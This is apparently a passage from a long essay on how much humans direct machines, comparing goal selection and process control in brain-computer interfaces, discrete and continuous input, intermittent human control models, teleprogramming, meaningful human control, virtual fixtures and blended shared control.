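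Research on brain-computer interfaces allows a closer comparison of the motion and waypoint steps. These interfaces record brain activity and turn it into commands for a device such as a cursor or an artificial limb. *Brain–computer interfaces as new brain output pathways* (Wolpaw, 2007) distinguished two ways to use the signal. In process control, the user guides the whole movement, for example by pushing a cursor left or right until it reaches its target. In goal selection, the user picks the target and software moves the cursor there. Process control roughly corresponds to the motion step of the survey flight, and goal selection to the waypoint step.

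Users of brain-computer interfaces moved a cursor jerkily, and their performance varied from one attempt to the next far more than it did with a joystick. Wolpaw doubted that the recording method was to blame, because users with electrodes implanted in the brain, which record individual nerve cells, did about as well as those with electrodes on the scalp, which pick up the blurred activity of millions. The best users with implants took 1.5 to 2.2 seconds to reach a target and hit 86 to 89 per cent of targets, while the best user with scalp electrodes took 1.9 seconds and hit 92 per cent, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the targets differed in size between studies.

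Wolpaw argued that process control was harder because of the work it gave the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In an ordinary movement, reflexes in the spinal cord make many of the fast corrections, and other regions help to keep the movement smooth. Under process control, the cortex has to make those corrections itself, through an output that it never evolved to use. Under goal selection, it only has to convey what the user wants, which software cannot supply. Wolpaw concluded that goal selection was both easier and more natural.

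His evidence for that conclusion was weak. He cited unpublished observations that people might spell faster and more reliably by selecting letters than by steering a cursor to them, but the two methods used different brain signals, which could explain any advantage.

Royer and He (2009) removed that problem in *Goal selection versus process control in a brain-computer interface*. Eight healthy young people, three trained and five new to the technology, controlled a cursor using scalp electrodes. Each used five versions of the task, three based on goal selection and two on process control. All five versions used the same control signal and similar signal processing, so the main difference was what the computer did with the signal. Royer, McCullough and He (2009) point out in *A Sensorimotor Rhythm based Goal Selection Brain-Computer Interface* that process control was then the usual strategy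 for such interfaces.

Goal selection was faster and produced more hits per run among both the trained and the untrained subjects. It was also more accurate for seven of the eight. If neither strategy had an advantage in accuracy, goal selection would still be more accurate for at least seven of eight people about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the result is fairly persuasive for such a small group. It does not show how large the advantage would be for other people.

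The 2009 comparison left open which strategy is easier to learn. In *Goal selection versus process control while learning to use a brain-computer interface*, Royer, Rose and He (2011) randomly assigned twenty healthy young people to one strategy or the other for eight sessions. Those who used goal selection needed less training to improve in speed and accuracy. The best user from each group then did two more sessions with all the versions in random order, and the advantage held, though this part involved only two people. None of the subjects had the paralysis that many of these devices are meant to help with.

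Goal selection also won on information transfer rate, which combines speed and accuracy. The usual formula for the information in one selection, in bits, is

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of targets and *P* is the proportion of correct selections. With four targets and 90 per cent accuracy, *B* is about 1.37 bits. At one selection every five seconds, the rate is about 16 bits a minute. The formula has no term for the route. Somebody who steers the cursor around an obstacle gets the same score as somebody whose software takes the cursor there in the same time, although the first person has determined more of what happened.

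The experiments therefore show that people can communicate a choice of target more quickly and reliably when the computer controls the movement. They do not measure how much of the outcome the user directs. An experimenter has to know the correct target in order to count hits, so the score measures whether that target was reached and leaves out the user's ability to decide which target is correct. Under goal selection the user also gives up control of the route, which is no loss when only the target matters.

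How a goal is reached matters more for speech. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* discusses devices that turn brain activity into a synthetic voice, and separates control over what the device speaks from control over how it speaks. A user who selects the sentence "That went well" has chosen the words but may be unable to make them sound sarcastic. An account of ordinary movement quoted in the paper complicates this distinction, because people are unaware of most of the muscle contractions that raise an arm but follow the movement and can adjust it on the way. Wolpaw's comparison with the spinal cord fits goal selection best when the device also allows such adjustments.

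Bin He, who worked on all of the comparisons above, also continued to develop process control. *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* (Doud, Lucas and colleagues, 2011), which he co-wrote, describes training three people to fly a simulated helicopter through electrodes on the scalp. The interface turned their brain signals into forces on the helicopter at every time step of the simulation. The study's stated aims included accuracy and a high level of user autonomy. Autonomy is a reasonable aim for free flight, where a menu of destinations would exclude most places a person might want to go.

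A menu can restrict the user even when it works well. In *User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System*, the user looks at an object for two seconds, and the system displays the actions it classifies as possible with that object. She imagines the movement assigned to one of them until the software has made five matching predictions. She then accepts or rejects the result, and the robot acts only if she accepts. She chooses both the object and the action, but she can only choose an action on the system's list. This single command also takes a two-second look, at least five decoded signals and a confirmation, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to the number of commands.

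### One channel for every step

With the survey aircraft, the equipment usually shows which step the operator is using. A stick sets a bank angle, a click on the map sets a waypoint, and a boundary sets a task. Commands in ordinary language lack this clue, because a surgeon can say "remove the gallbladder" or "move left a little" into the same microphone. The first command covers an entire operation, while the second covers only a few millimetres even though it has more words.

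A person can also use speech to correct a robot's movements as they happen. Suppose the surgeon watches an instrument and says "left", "a bit more" and "stop". Each utterance is a separate symbolic command, but she is making the corrections herself, about as fast as she can talk. If she says "clip the duct" and waits, the robot makes the corrections. A single sentence can also work at two steps, as in "clip the duct, but keep the left hand still". To classify any of these commands, an observer has to know what the robot did between utterances. The same is true of written instructions to software agents.

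In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a surgical robot around such a channel. It has two learned parts. The upper part plans in words, giving the lower part either its next task or a correction when it has made an error. The lower part turns those words into movements of the instruments. They tested the robot on part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention. The gallbladders were outside the body, and the robot had not encountered them before.

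Eight successes in eight attempts is an impressive result but a small sample. A robot with a true success rate of 69 per cent would succeed every time in about one of every twenty sets of eight attempts. Tissue on a bench does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing, so the success rate in living patients could well be lower.

The technology magazine New Atlas reports that the robot can respond to spoken commands from medical staff and correct itself as it works. In the eight successes, the robot ran without human help, and the planner issued the corrective instructions. A transcript of the channel could therefore contain a series of small corrections, which usually indicates that a person is steering closely, even though no person spoke. Anyone using the transcript to measure human direction would first have to find out whether a person or the planner issued each instruction.

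## What "discrete" and "continuous" can mean

An old-fashioned lift has an attendant who works a lever. He pushes it up to go up, pushes it further to go faster, and eases it back as the lift nears the floor. In a modern lift, the passenger presses a button for the floor they want. Most people would readily call the attendant's control continuous and the passenger's discrete, because the two inputs differ in four ways at once.

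The attendant's and the passenger's inputs differ in time, since the attendant keeps his hand on the lever for the whole ride and the passenger presses a button once. In this sense, an input is continuous if the person gives it without a break while the machine works, and discrete if she gives it occasionally. The inputs also differ in value, because the lever can rest anywhere in its range but the passenger must pick from a fixed set of buttons.

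The lever and the button also differ in form. The lever's command is analogic because pushing up resembles going up, while the button's is symbolic because the 7 only stands for the seventh floor. Finally, they differ in content. The lever determines the lift's movement from moment to moment, which amounts to a path, whereas the button specifies an end state and leaves the movement to the machine.

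Writers seldom specify which of these senses of "continuous" and "discrete" they mean. Yang and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who marks where a row of stitches should go, and they call her control discrete. Her input is clearly discrete only in time, in that she gives it occasionally. She can put the marks anywhere on the tissue, she does so by pointing at the place she means, and the marks trace a line.

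The terms "symbolic" and "analogic", which describe a command's form, come from the MIT laboratory that built SUPERMAN. Under its 1979 definitions, an operator gives a symbolic command by typing a string of symbols or pushing a dedicated button or switch. She gives an analogic command by moving a joystick or a replica of the arm, and the geometry of her movement matches the geometry of what it means. The laboratory also classified letters and numbers as symbolic displays, and pictures and diagrams as analogic ones.

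### Seven inputs, sorted four ways

Other devices combine the four senses in ways that the lift does not.

| Input | Time | Value | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick that sets a hand's speed | Unbroken | Graded | Analogic | Path |
| Fixed-rate switches, one for each direction | Unbroken while the hand moves | Fixed set | Arguable | Path |
| Hold-to-run pedal | Unbroken | Fixed set (down or up) | Symbolic | Neither, only permission to go on |
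| Numerical dial | Occasional | Graded | Partly each | End state |
| Waypoint dragged on a map | Occasional | Graded | Analogic | End state |
| Spoken "stop" | Occasional | Fixed set | Symbolic | End state |
| Demonstration recorded every 0.1 second | Unbroken in recording, one press at replay | Graded | Analogic in recording, symbolic at replay | Path |

The joystick is continuous in every column, the spoken "stop" is discrete in every column, and the other five inputs are mixed. For example, someone who drags a waypoint across a map gives an occasional command for an end state, as the lift passenger does, but her movement is as graded and analogic as the attendant's.

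The 1979 definitions do not settle how to classify switches. A switch is symbolic by definition, yet the laboratory listed SUPERMAN's rate switches among the ways the operator interacts with the arm analogically. That makes sense if the switch for moving left sits to the left of the switch for moving right. A dial is similarly hard to classify because turning it further to get more is analogic, but reading "200" off its scale is not.

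The hold-to-run pedal is the most misleading entry. Suppose a robot runs a forty-second stored program only while the operator holds the pedal down. The log shows forty seconds of unbroken input. It would show the same for any other program of that length, because the pedal conveys only the operator's consent to continue.

An operator can also turn a position chosen from a graded range into an item on a menu. With Chu and colleagues' system, she used joysticks to move the arm to any position within its reach, then stored that position under a number. Later she could send the arm back by pressing keys for "go to", "point" and "8", and then a key to execute the command. The system held only ten such points, partly to avoid overloading her memory.

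Chu and colleagues took their reason for combining the two forms of command from earlier work by Verplank. A symbol suits a task that is completely specified in advance, while direct control suits a complicated movement that won't be repeated.

### Every digital input is a series of samples

Engineers also call a signal "discrete" when a computer records it at separate moments and in steps of a fixed size. By that standard no digital input is continuous. Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, had people steer a sliding seat with a wheel that turned through 900 degrees in 15,000 steps of 0.06 degrees. The system ran at 100 cycles a second. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo‐manual tracking*, recorded a joystick 1,000 times a second with 16-bit precision, or 65,536 possible values.

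Steps this fine make no practical difference. One step of the wheel changed the speed of the seat by about half a millimetre a second, which the person in it would probably not notice. SUPERMAN recorded demonstrations much more coarsely, at ten positions a second, and the computer filled in the movement between them. Ten samples a second can still represent any movement slower than five cycles a second, which probably covers most of what an operator does deliberately with an arm.

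Sampling makes the distinction between a path and an end state less clear, though, because a recorded path is a list of positions a tenth of a second apart. The survey aircraft's route is also a list of positions, but they are 10 or 40 seconds apart. An arm has hardly any time to go wrong in a tenth of a second, but in 40 seconds a gust can push the aircraft well off its route, and something then has to detect and correct the error. The spacing of the points therefore determines how much correction is needed between them.

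### Do people steer continuously?

The standard mathematical description of a person at a joystick treats her as a continuous controller. Engineers developed it during and after the Second World War for tasks such as tracking aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. Ivancevic and Jovanovic (2009), in *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control*, give a simple and widely used version, the crossover model:

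*H* = *K* exp(−*τs*) / *s*.

*H* is a transfer function, which describes how a system turns an input into an output. Here the input is the error that the operator sees and the output is the movement of whatever she controls. The symbol *s* belongs to the Laplace transform, a method of writing equations about change over time as ordinary algebra. Dividing by *s* means adding up over time, and multiplying by exp(−*τs*) means delaying by *τ* seconds. *K* is the gain, or how strongly she reacts. In ordinary notation the model is

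*v*(*t*) = *K e*(*t* − *τ*),

so the controlled object moves towards its target at a speed of *K* times the error that existed *τ* seconds earlier.

This is the rule that the operator of the arm on the Moon followed, but with reaction time in place of the radio delay. If *τ* is 0.2 seconds, the error shrinks without overshoot as long as *K* is below about 1.8 per second. The swings grow if *K* is above about 7.9 per second.

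The model is named for the frequency at which *H* has a size of one, which is *K* radians a second. The operator can suppress disturbances well below that frequency but can do little about those well above it. With a *K* of 3 and the same delay, she would remove about four-fifths of a drift that repeated every ten seconds, but could not reduce one that repeated every half second.

The formula usually describes the person and the machine together, because people adapt to what they are controlling. When the stick sets a speed, the machine adds up the stick's input over time, and the person only pushes the stick in proportion to the error, after a delay. When the stick sets a position, the person has to do the adding up by moving the stick for as long as the error lasts. A longer version of the model has further terms for anticipation, smoothing and muscle lag in the hand and arm.

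In both versions the person responds to the error at every instant. In work published in 1947, the psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that people do not respond this way. He and a colleague, Vince, studied how people follow a target that jumps unexpectedly. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013) summarises the finding that a person reacts late to a second jump if it comes soon after the first, as if she could not plan another response until she had finished planning the one before.

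Craik and Vince concluded that people control things through a series of separate movements, two or three a second. The person plans each movement from what she has just seen and carries it out without correcting it on the way. Researchers call such movements ballistic. Craik thought this was true even when the result looked smooth. Muscles, limbs and the inertia of the machine smooth the transitions between movements.

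For more than sixty years the evidence came mainly from separate jumps, which left open whether the theory applied to tasks that need constant attention. Van de Kamp and colleagues tested this with thirteen people who used a joystick to make a dot follow a jumping target. The joystick set the dot's position, speed or acceleration. People responded more slowly to a second jump if it came within about 250 milliseconds of the first when they controlled position, 350 when they controlled speed and 550 when they controlled acceleration. For speed and acceleration, the effect appeared only when the target reversed direction, so it is not a general failure to notice the target between movements.

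Loram, Gollee and colleagues (2010), in *Human control of an inverted pendulum*, asked whether people need continuous control. They had people balance a simulated upside-down pendulum either by holding a joystick or by tapping it gently. When tapping, people could not make corrections between taps. Van de Kamp and colleagues report that tapping felt natural, worked best at about two taps a second and let people cope better with unexpected changes than holding the stick did. This is good evidence that people can do without continuous control, but weaker evidence that they already do so when they hold the stick.

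Gollee and colleagues compared intermittent and continuous models of human control. Twelve people used a joystick to control a dot while an unpredictable disturbance pushed it around. In the intermittent model, the person acts on a prediction and looks again only when the prediction is off by more than a threshold. This model accounted for 77 to 87 per cent of the power in the joystick signal, a measure of how much the signal varied, while a continuous model accounted for 8 to 48 per cent.

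Those figures somewhat overstate the case for the intermittent model. A continuous model normally treats the unexplained part as noise in the person's senses and muscles, and Gollee and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous model with such noise had previously given the most complete and accurate account of this kind of data. But when they calculated the noise needed to fit their own results, it varied between conditions in ways that did not match what researchers knew about noise in humans. That counts against the continuous model, though less strongly than the percentages do. In one of the four conditions, they also told people to wait as long as possible before intervening, which made intermittent control almost certain.

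Driving gives a more familiar example. Nguyen and Benderius (2025), in *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, had fourteen people drive round bends in virtual reality. They described the turning of the steering wheel as a sum of ballistic corrections, each with a bell-shaped speed:

*w*(*t*) = Σ *a* exp[−(*t* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²].

Here *w* is how fast the wheel turns, *a* is the strength of a correction, *μ* is the time of its peak and 4*σ* is its length, which they limited to between 0.28 and 0.69 seconds. If *a* is 20 degrees a second and *σ* is 0.1 second, the correction takes 0.4 seconds and turns the wheel by about five degrees. If an identical correction starts 0.2 seconds later, the two merge into a smooth turn of ten degrees with one peak in its speed, so someone watching the wheel could not tell that the driver had made two decisions.

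Intermittent steering looks smooth because its bumps overlap, but this overlap also makes the theory hard to test. Enough overlapping bumps will fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit does not prove that the driver produced the bumps. According to a project summary from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, both the intermittent and the continuous model are compatible with people's responses to the usual test disturbances. Gindin, Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2019) called the question "still an open issue" in *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control*, and Liu and colleagues were still analysing steering as continuous feedback in 2026.

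Operators can also make a continuous device discrete in value. Suppose a joystick sets the acceleration of a cart, up to one metre per second squared. The fastest way to move the cart four metres is to push the stick fully forward for two seconds and then pull it fully back for two. Using only the two extremes of a graded control in this way is called bang-bang control, and Ivancevic and Jovanovic report that people often use it for large movements. In one study they cite, operators of machines that, like the cart, responded indirectly to the stick did up to 50 per cent better with a stick that switched sharply between values than with a graded one. The investigators thought that sharp pulses made the machine's response easier to predict.

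People often avoid the extreme inputs, perhaps because they allow for their own reaction time. If the operator reverses the stick 0.2 seconds late and holds it there until the cart stops, she overshoots by 84 centimetres at full acceleration but only 59 centimetres at half acceleration.

If Craik was right, even the most hands-on steering consists of two or three commands a second, and a strict reading of the time sense would make all human control discrete. But the gaps between a person's ballistic movements differ from the gaps between set points, because the machine continuously corrects the result between set points, while neither the person nor the machine corrects it during a ballistic movement.

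### Three inputs for one assistive arm

Pascher, Zinta and Gerken (2024), in *Exploring of Discrete and Continuous Input Control for AI-enhanced Assistive Robotic Arms*, varied the input device and kept the rest of the system the same. They used a type of robotic arm meant for people who cannot easily use their own arms. The robotic arm can move and turn in more directions than a joystick can, so the user normally has to keep switching modes. Their software reduces this switching by suggesting a useful combination of movements, shown as arrows in a headset. The user moves the arm forwards or backwards along the suggestion, or asks for the next one.

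Fourteen people each used three devices to pick up a block and place it on a target, eight times with each device. The devices were the thumbstick of a small games controller, a set of large buttons, and the headset itself, which the user tilted up to advance the arm, tilted down to reverse it and rolled to the right to change the suggestion. Pascher and colleagues class the thumbstick and head movements as continuous input and the buttons as discrete.

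Everyone managed the task with all three inputs. On a workload scale from 1 to 100, the buttons averaged 36, the thumbstick 41 and the head movements 60. The difference between the buttons and the thumbstick could easily be chance, although people rated the buttons as more useful and easier to use. The gap between the two continuous inputs, the thumbstick and head movements, was larger. Pascher and colleagues suspected that the headset was too heavy for precise movement. Three participants wanted head control to be stop-and-go, and one of them said this would keep the robot from moving by accident when the user returned her head to the neutral position.

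"Discrete" here describes only the value of the input. With each device, the user watched the arm and decided when it had gone far enough, and the same software worked out the suggestions. Replacing the thumbstick with buttons therefore changed the input type without passing any of the user's decisions to the machine. A scale that treated discrete input as a sign of less human direction would still rank button users below thumbstick users. The experiment was small and mainly measured preferences, so it cannot show which device is better for someone who needs such an arm every day.

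### Turning movements into commands

In teleprogramming, the input is continuous at one end of a radio or acoustic link and discrete at the other. Paul, Lindsay and colleagues developed it at the University of Pennsylvania for work under water and in space, where the delay can reach about 20 seconds (*Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay*, 1993). Operators of earlier systems coped with delay by moving and waiting, or by sending larger commands, whereas an operator using teleprogramming moves her hand as if there were no delay.

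The operator works with a computer simulation of the remote site. She holds the end of a small robot arm that serves as her control, and when she moves it, a picture of the remote arm moves at once. When the pictured arm touches a surface, motors in her control push back, so she can slide the arm along the side of a box and feel her way into the corner.

Meanwhile the software converts her movements into symbolic commands. It produces one every second, or immediately if the pictured arm makes or breaks contact with something. Most commands are for either plain movements or guarded ones, which end when the arm meets a surface. The remote robot receives the commands and carries them out several seconds after the operator's own movements.

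The software has to infer what she intends. If her hand drifts along the edge of a box, she may want to follow the edge or may just be passing. Paul and colleagues therefore had the control pull her hand gently towards likely movements, such as a straight line or flat contact with a surface. If she lets it pull her, the software can infer her intention fairly reliably. If she wants to go somewhere else, she pushes a little harder, which the software can also detect.

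The remote robot cannot just copy the commands, because the model is never exact. The robot determines how hard to press, allows for friction and uses its own sensors to tell whether it has touched something. If the result does not match the command, it stops and reports back. The operator's picture then returns to the point where the trouble began, and she can feel a replay of what the real arm sensed before she carries on. SUPERMAN's program for removing a nut included a test to decide what to do next. Paul and colleagues left such tests out and preferred to wait for the operator, because no programmer can foresee everything that might go wrong and each remedy can also go wrong.

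In early trials the robot explored an open box and could carry out around 100 commands before an error. The conversion also lost some of the operator's movement. Each command described a straight line, so if she traced a circle in eight seconds, the robot would follow an eight-sided figure. For a circle with a radius of ten centimetres, the middle of each side would lie about eight millimetres inside the curve.

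Accurate records of the same work would differ depending on where they were made. A recording of the operator's hand would show an unbroken, graded, analogic input that described a path, while a recording of the link would show about one symbolic command a second.

### Who closes which loop

The two observers could agree on who corrects the real arm. The operator closes a control loop around the simulation, the robot closes one around the real arm, and the operator steps in when the robot reports an error. Judged by who corrects the real arm, teleprogramming is discrete control, even though the operator's hand is almost always moving.

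A spoken "stop" is discrete in all four senses, but it can still close the control loop. Suppose a crane lowers a crate at a steady speed, and the person in charge watches and says "stop" when the crate is a centimetre above the floor. The crane cannot measure that distance, so her one word closes the loop. The operator with her foot on the hold-to-run pedal gives far more input but corrects none of the robot's movements. The only loop she closes is her own comparison of what she sees with what she is prepared to let continue.

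A measure of human direction therefore needs to establish whether the human or the automation closes each control loop. Whether an input is discrete or continuous in time, value, form or content is at best a clue to that. The measure must treat the loops separately because one event can involve several. After a gust, for example, the survey aircraft's autopilot in CRUISE mode restores the aircraft's direction, but only the operator can bring it back to its line.

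This reading is harder to apply, because loops are harder to observe than inputs. From a log or a video of the operator's hands, an observer can tell how often she acted, what values she could choose and what form her commands took. To know who closed a loop, the observer also needs to know what the machine sensed, what it did between inputs and what the operator was looking at. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* models a distracted driver who looks at the road only now and then but adjusts her speed continuously. Between glances, her input continues without new information about the car ahead.

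The most direct test is to disturb the process and see whether the person or the automation responds. Liu and colleagues pushed their sliding seat from side to side in an unpredictable pattern and compared the pushes with the movements of the steering wheel. If a driver had cancelled the pushes perfectly, the wheel's effect would have matched them in size with no lag. If an automatic controller had cancelled them before the driver noticed them, the wheel would have shown no related movement.

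Such a test requires permission to interfere, which is easier to get for a seat in a laboratory than for an instrument inside a patient or a car at a junction. The test must also run long enough to capture infrequent corrections. Liu and colleagues analysed two minutes of steering at a time, which is long enough for a driver who corrects constantly but would probably miss a supervisor who makes a correction once a week. For machines already in service, an observer may have to rely on design documents and the manufacturer's own tests, if the manufacturer will share them.

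## Whether coarser input means less human direction

An observer who has established that a machine corrects itself between commands may want to go further, and conclude that the person commanding it directs it less than someone who steers. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Coarser input fixes less of the machine's behaviour.
2. The machine decides whatever the input leaves open.
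3. A person directs a machine to the extent that her input fixes its behaviour.

If all three are true, a person who gives coarser input directs the machine less, and the machine takes over the direction she gives up. The survey aircraft seems to support this. The operator chooses every turn when she flies with the stick. When she only draws the boundary of the field, the planning software determines which end the aircraft starts from.

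The claim that she directs less follows from the other two premises, without the premise that the machine decides the rest. Only the claim that the machine has taken something over depends on that premise, so she could direct less even if the machine has taken nothing over.

### One button press can fix every movement

Suppose a machinist wants to cut a metal bracket with a curved edge. On a hand-operated milling machine, she turns two handwheels for forty minutes to keep the cutter close to a line scratched on the metal. On a computer-controlled machine, she first writes a program of 3,000 lines, each giving the cutter's next position to a hundredth of a millimetre and the speed of the move. Then she clamps the metal in place, presses a button and stands back while the motors' control loops hold the cutter to the programmed path.

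The operator's input during the cut is extremely coarse, yet it fixes almost all of the machine's behaviour. The handwheels take finer input but fix less of that behaviour, because her hands wander by a few tenths of a millimetre in ways she doesn't choose.

A defender of the argument can reply that the program is also input, given in advance, like the movements that SUPERMAN's operator recorded for later replay. This seems right, and it preserves the premise that coarser input determines less. But then the machinist's input during the cut doesn't show how much she directs, because a machine that scanned a block of metal and planned its own cuts might start with the same button press.

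The reply also raises the question of whose input counts. If a colleague wrote the program and the machinist only loaded it, most of the direction came from the colleague. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe early industrial robots such as the Unimate this way, with engineers designing the logic beforehand and operators monitoring the robot at work. Robots that mill bone to a surgical plan involve a similar division of work.

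A 2024 taxonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo separates some of the properties that the argument treats as one. One of its scales rates how little the operator does while the robot runs, and another rates how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance. The milling machine would score high on the first and close to zero on the second. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, rate their own robot arm low on the first scale and high on the second. Its user has to work a joystick the whole time, but the software calculates a new route from wherever the arm is.

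### Who settles what the command leaves open

A lift passenger who presses 7 does not specify the route, the acceleration or the top speed. The shaft fixes the route, the motor limits the speed, and an engineer chose the acceleration years ago so that passengers would keep their balance. It would be odd to say that the lift decided any of these. Similarly, a robot told to reach the far end of a corridor barely wider than itself has only one route to take.

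The passenger directs the lift less than the old attendant did with his lever, because she does not choose its acceleration. This does not show that the lift has become more autonomous, because an engineer made that choice instead. The total amount of human direction may be unchanged, even though the passenger's share is smaller.

A better reply is that designers settle only the cases they foresaw or covered with a rule. For a lift, that is nearly every case. The designers of a surgical robot that learns from recorded operations choose the recordings and the training method, but they probably cannot tell in advance what the robot will do with an unusually shaped organ. It is fair to say that the robot decides in such a case, because it selects one of many movements in response to what it senses, in a situation nobody considered.

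The premise that the machine decides whatever the command leaves unspecified is false of lifts and roughly true of learned robots. The command may be equally brief in both cases, so its length does not help distinguish them.

### Choosing the goal, understanding the machine and stopping it

The third premise measures direction by how much behaviour a person fixes, whatever that behaviour is. Work on meaningful human control starts from a case in which this measure gives the wrong answer. The campaign organisation Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) quotes Article 36's example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information, much like the American delegation's operator who approves strikes by reflex.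 Her input fixes exactly when the weapon fires, so the premise implies that she directs the firing completely.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, which is tested by asking what it would do if those were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A machine can likewise do what its operator wants for the wrong reasons, and keep doing it when she would want something else.

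Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision avoidance in aircraft, where software can swerve away from another aeroplane in a split second. The usual policy is for the pilot to defer to it, though she can override it. She gives no input during the swerve, but she had a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system would let her do what she ought to do. If a fault she could not have known about causes a crash, responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors.

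Neither condition depends on how large or frequent anyone's inputs are. Liu and Xu add that people should set the system's goals and have the final say over crucial choices, though they also report that no definition of meaningful human control is generally accepted.

The milling machine does badly by this standard. Suppose the machinist has left a clamp in the path of the cutter. She has good reason to want the machine to stop, but it cannot detect the clamp and will cut into it unless she presses the stop button in time. A machine with a camera and some freedom to alter its path would respond to her reason better, even though she had specified less of its behaviour.

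The first of two good replies on behalf of the premise is that meaningful human control is a theory of responsibility, not direction. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can be under meaningful human control without always responding to its operator's reasons, as long as it responds sufficiently to those of other people, such as its designers or legislators. A rail passenger might accept that a train is under meaningful human control in this sense without thinking that she is driving it.

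The second reply is that details can matter as much as goals. A surgeon may care a great deal about which side of a nerve the instrument passes, but she doesn't control this if she chooses only the end point. Inputs are also easier to count than reasons, although in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have tried to turn the tracking of reasons into design requirements for cars that either a person or the software can drive.

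Both replies seem sound, but they support a narrower premise, that a person directs a machine to the extent that she knowingly decides the differences that matter to her. On that premise, coarser input means less direction only if it leaves open something she cares about. The surgeon loses direction when she hands over the path around the nerve, while the lift passenger loses none that she would miss. An input log does not record what either of them cares about.

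The same kind of command can also require very different amounts of work from the person who gives it. Ficuciello and colleagues compare a robot that mills bone with one that sews bowel. Both are under discrete control, but soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon probably has to check the sewing robot more often and think harder about what she sees.

### Steering without much say

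A person can give a system detailed, continuous input and still not direct it closely. Virtual fixtures are one of several designs in which this can happen. They are software limits on the movement of a tool that a person is guiding. Some hold the tool near a path or surface, and others keep it out of a forbidden region, such as the area around an artery. A surgeon feels these limits as resistance in certain directions.

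A simple fixture of the guiding type follows the rule

*v* = *k* (*f*ₐ + *c f*ₛ),

where *v* is the velocity of the tool, *f*ₐ is the part of the surgeon's push that points along the path, *f*ₛ is the part that points sideways, and *k* is the speed that each unit of force produces. The number *c* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much sideways movement the fixture allows. Let *k* be 10 millimetres a second for each newton and *c* be 0.1. If the surgeon pushes with two newtons at 30 degrees to the path, the tool moves at 17.3 millimetres a second along the path and only one millimetre a second sideways. Its course is about three degrees off the path instead of 30. If *c* is zero, she cannot leave the path however hard she pushes.

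A record of the surgeon's hand movements would look much the same with any value of *c*. Ficuciello and colleagues contrast these fixtures with software that removes hand tremor. Removing tremor brings the robot's movement closer to what the surgeon intends, while a fixture may act against what she consciously intends. They therefore want her to be able to override the fixture, with enough time and information to judge when she should. If she drew the fixture's boundary herself before the operation, it enforces her earlier decision, much as the milling program does. If the robot learned where to put the boundary, Ficuciello and colleagues think she needs to check it more closely.

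Flight envelope protection works similarly. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's flight computers limit the bank to 67 degrees, even if the pilot holds the stick hard over. At ordinary angles the stick works as she expects, but at the limit it cannot increase the bank. Her stick movements do not show how her authority changes with the state of the aircraft.

Virtual fixtures are a form of shared control, in which the human and the computer act on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they take turns having full control of the task. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly, requiring that the human and the computer each be able to do the task alone under ideal conditions. This excludes warning lights, which do not act, and some stability systems, which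 make corrections too fast for any person.

Traded control suits tasks where the person has plenty of time to take over, because she can safely attend to something else in the meantime. Aviation has used it for decades, and its well-known problems there include confusion over who is in control and the loss of manual skill. Abbink and colleagues hope that shared control will reduce such problems, but they acknowledge that solid evidence is lacking. Under traded control, a person's average level of control is not very informative, because it doesn't show when she was in control. Someone who drives by hand for ten minutes of an hour's journey has full control for a sixth of the time, whether those minutes cover an empty car park or every difficult junction on the route.

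Shared control of a vehicle comes in two main forms. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software both apply force to the same steering wheel. Each can feel or measure what the other is doing, and the position of the wheel is their joint product. Anyone who records only that position will credit the driver with some of the software's steering. In input mixing, the software combines the driver's command with its own after she has given it. The usual formula is a weighted average, known as blending:

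*u* = *a h* + (1 − *a*) *m*,

where *h* is the human input, *m* is the machine input, *u* is the command that the vehicle carries out, and *a* is the human's share, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the user of a powered wheelchair steers right at 20 degrees a second, while the software would turn left at 30 to avoid a table. Her joystick can command at most 60 degrees a second. In the data table, positive numbers mean right and negative numbers mean left.

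| Human share *a* | Result when she commands 20 | Result when she commands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 15 |
| 0.2 | −20 | −12 |
| 0 | −30 | −30 |

With equal shares, the chair turns slightly left even though she is steering right. She can still overrule the software by pushing the stick all the way. With a share of 0.2 she cannot, although her steering is just as continuous. In this example, she needs a share of more than one third to turn right at all. If the software's command were also to turn right at 20, the chair would turn right at 20 for any value of *a*. The share therefore matters only when the two commands differ, and even then she may be able to compensate for a small share by pushing the stick further.

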